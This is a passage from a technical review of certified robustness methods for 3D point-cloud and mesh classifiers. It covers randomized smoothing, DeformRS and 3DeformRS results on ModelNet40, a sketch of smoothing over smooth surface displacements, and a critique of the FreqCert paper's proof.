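The defender can only estimate the probabilities by sampling. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, therefore gives the formula with a lower confidence bound for pA and an upper one for pB, and the resulting certificate typically holds with 99.9% confidence. The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network, and only to changes smaller than r. Chang and colleagues could have succeeded against smoothed skeleton classifiers without contradicting a valid certificate if their attack moved the joints by more than r.

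The simplest form of randomized smoothing adds noise to every coordinate, but it handles rotation poorly because a slight turn moves every point. In *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates*, Schuchardt and Günnemann (2022) used noise with σ = 0.1 on ModelNet40, where the Euclidean norm of an object's full coordinate vector averages 19.17. With their 10,000 samples, the certified radius could not exceed about 0.32. Turning an average object by just 2° changes that vector by a distance of roughly 0.5, which exceeds this limit, and the share of randomly perturbed objects with a certificate fell almost to zero at that angle.

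Schuchardt and Günnemann avoided this by using a rotation-invariant classifier. If rotating the altered object back brings it within the certified radius of the original, its label must be the same, so the certificate only has to cover the part of the change that rotation can't undo. The share of certified objects stayed almost constant for rotations up to 10°, the largest angle tested. A more complex certificate that makes the best possible use of the invariance brought no meaningful benefit in these tests.

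The proof is harder to extend to bending because it relies on the noise having the same distribution after the object rotates, which is not true after it bends. Neighbouring triangles share vertices, so the effect of the noise on their edge lengths depends partly on the angle between them. Smoothing an intrinsic classifier may therefore make it sensitive to bending.

### Certificates for families of deformations

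A defender can also randomise the deformation instead of the coordinates. Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2021) did this for images in *DeformRS*. To protect against rotation, they rotate the image by many random angles and average the predictions. The attacker's change is then a single number, the angle. Because angles repeat after a full turn, they sample the angle uniformly from −λ to λ, and the certified radius is λ(pA − pB).

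Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier both labels correctly and has a certificate for at a given radius. Alfarra and colleagues achieved 91.8% on the small photographs of CIFAR10 and 39% on the larger ones of ImageNet for all rotations up to 10°. They achieved 96.8% on handwritten digits for rotations up to 30°.

*3DeformRS* (Pérez, Pérez and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to point clouds and tested four networks on ModelNet40 and ScanObjectNN, whose objects are mainly rigid. The table gives the average certified radius on ModelNet40, with angles in radians. The columns use different units, so radii can be compared only within a column.

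| Network | Rotation, one axis | Rotation, three axes | Twisting | Tapering | Any linear change with a shift | Noise on every point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 2.64 | 0.21 | 2.48 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| PointNet++ | 1.45 | 0.25 | 1.66 | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| DGCNN | 1.29 | 0.26 | 1.78 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| CurveNet | 0.76 | 0.34 | 1.51 | 1.09 | 0.26 | 0.08 |

PointNet's radius of 2.64 radians (151°) reflects its training on objects turned about the same axis. On ScanObjectNN, where it had no such training, the radius was 0.30 radians (17°). Pérez and colleagues also found that training on twisted objects increased the certified radius for rotation, and that training on one deformation changed ordinary accuracy by less than 1.5 percentage points.

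They compared their method on 100 ModelNet40 objects with 3DCertify, which analyses the network's calculations directly. For a 3° rotation and 1,024 points per object, they certified 100% of the correctly classified objects, compared with 37.1% for 3DCertify. With 64 points, the difference was much smaller, at 97.8% compared with 93.5%. Some of the advantage comes from proving a weaker guarantee than 3DCertify's, which is certain and applies to the original network.

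None of these families describes how an animal or a face deforms. Twisting rotates the whole object by an angle that changes along one axis, and a linear change stretches every part in the same way. A horse lowering its head deforms in neither of these ways. A certificate against twisting also doesn't cover an attack that thickens one leg.

### Smoothing over a smooth displacement

The displacements that Mariani and colleagues use would be a more suitable family. Alfarra and colleagues did something similar with images. They built smooth distortions from a few low-frequency cosine waves and randomised the eight coefficients, obtaining certified accuracies of 90% on handwritten digits and 80% on CIFAR10 at a radius of 0.2. No equivalent for surfaces seems to exist, so what follows is an illustration.

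The defender would classify many copies X + Φε, where ε contains 120 random coefficients with standard deviation σ, and return the most common label. If Φ were fixed, the certificate would cover every displacement Φv for which the vector v is shorter than r. On a surface of unit area, the length of v equals the root-mean-square displacement.

With pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 1.28σ. The noise moves the surface by about √120 · σ, or 11σ, so it has to be 8.5 times as large as the displacement it protects against. Without the restriction to smooth displacements, noise on all 15,069 coordinates of a CoMA face would have to be 96 times as large. Even with the restriction, the noise needed is large, because the targeted attack on CoMA moved faces by an average of about 3 mm. To certify against displacements of that size, the classifier would have to recognise people nine times out of ten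 after random smooth deformations of more than 2.5 cm. This seems out of reach for faces, though it might be feasible for distinguishing a few species of animal or with fewer than 40 eigenfunctions.

The defender must also compute the eigenfunction basis from the possibly attacked X′, because the original X is unavailable. With this basis written as Φ′, the random copies are X + Φv + Φ′ε, but the proof applies to copies of the form X + Φ(v + ε), in which the attack only shifts the centre of the noise. Because Φ′ also depends on v, the formula for r no longer applies.

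The noise uses the first 40 eigenfunctions, and its distribution stays the same if one of them changes sign or two of them swap places. But if the 40th and 41st eigenvalues are close, a small deformation can swap their eigenfunctions and change which displacements the noise contains. A proof would need to bound this change using the gap between the two eigenvalues.

If all meshes number their vertices in the same way, a fixed basis computed from a template face or animal would avoid the problem. Stolik and colleagues' shared basis is close to this. The certificate would then cover only displacements built from the template's patterns. If an attacker built a displacement from the victim mesh's own eigenfunctions, a small part of it would fall outside the certified family, and the defender would have to handle that part separately.

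### A recent spectral certificate

*Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (Zhou, Wang and Chen, 2025) presents FreqCert, a certification method based on the frequencies of a point cloud. FreqCert links each point to its 20 nearest neighbours and computes the eigenvectors of the resulting graph. It assigns points to 32 overlapping frequency bands, draws 128 points for each band, classifies each set separately and takes a majority vote. Zhou and colleagues report certificates on ModelNet40 for combined displacements of up to 0.12, compared with 0.02 for ordinary randomised smoothing.

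The proof does not support these figures. It shows at most that each point stays in its band, but the points within a band have still moved, so the network may classify them differently. It also keeps the eigenvectors fixed while the points move, the same problem as with Φ′. One step relies on the inequality 2x + x² < x/2, which is false for every positive x. Another step replaces a factor of 1/(4√K) with √K/8, where K is the number of frequencies kept. With the paper's K of 128, this would make the radius 64 times too large even if the rest of the proof were correct.

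The attack results are still useful as empirical evidence. At a combined displacement of 1.25, FreqCert kept 69 to 79% accuracy across three networks and two attacks, while IF-Defense kept 58 to 74%. The paper does not describe an attack designed to defeat both the frequency bands and the vote. All the tests again use mainly rigid objects. No certificate for meshes or deformable shapes seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026.
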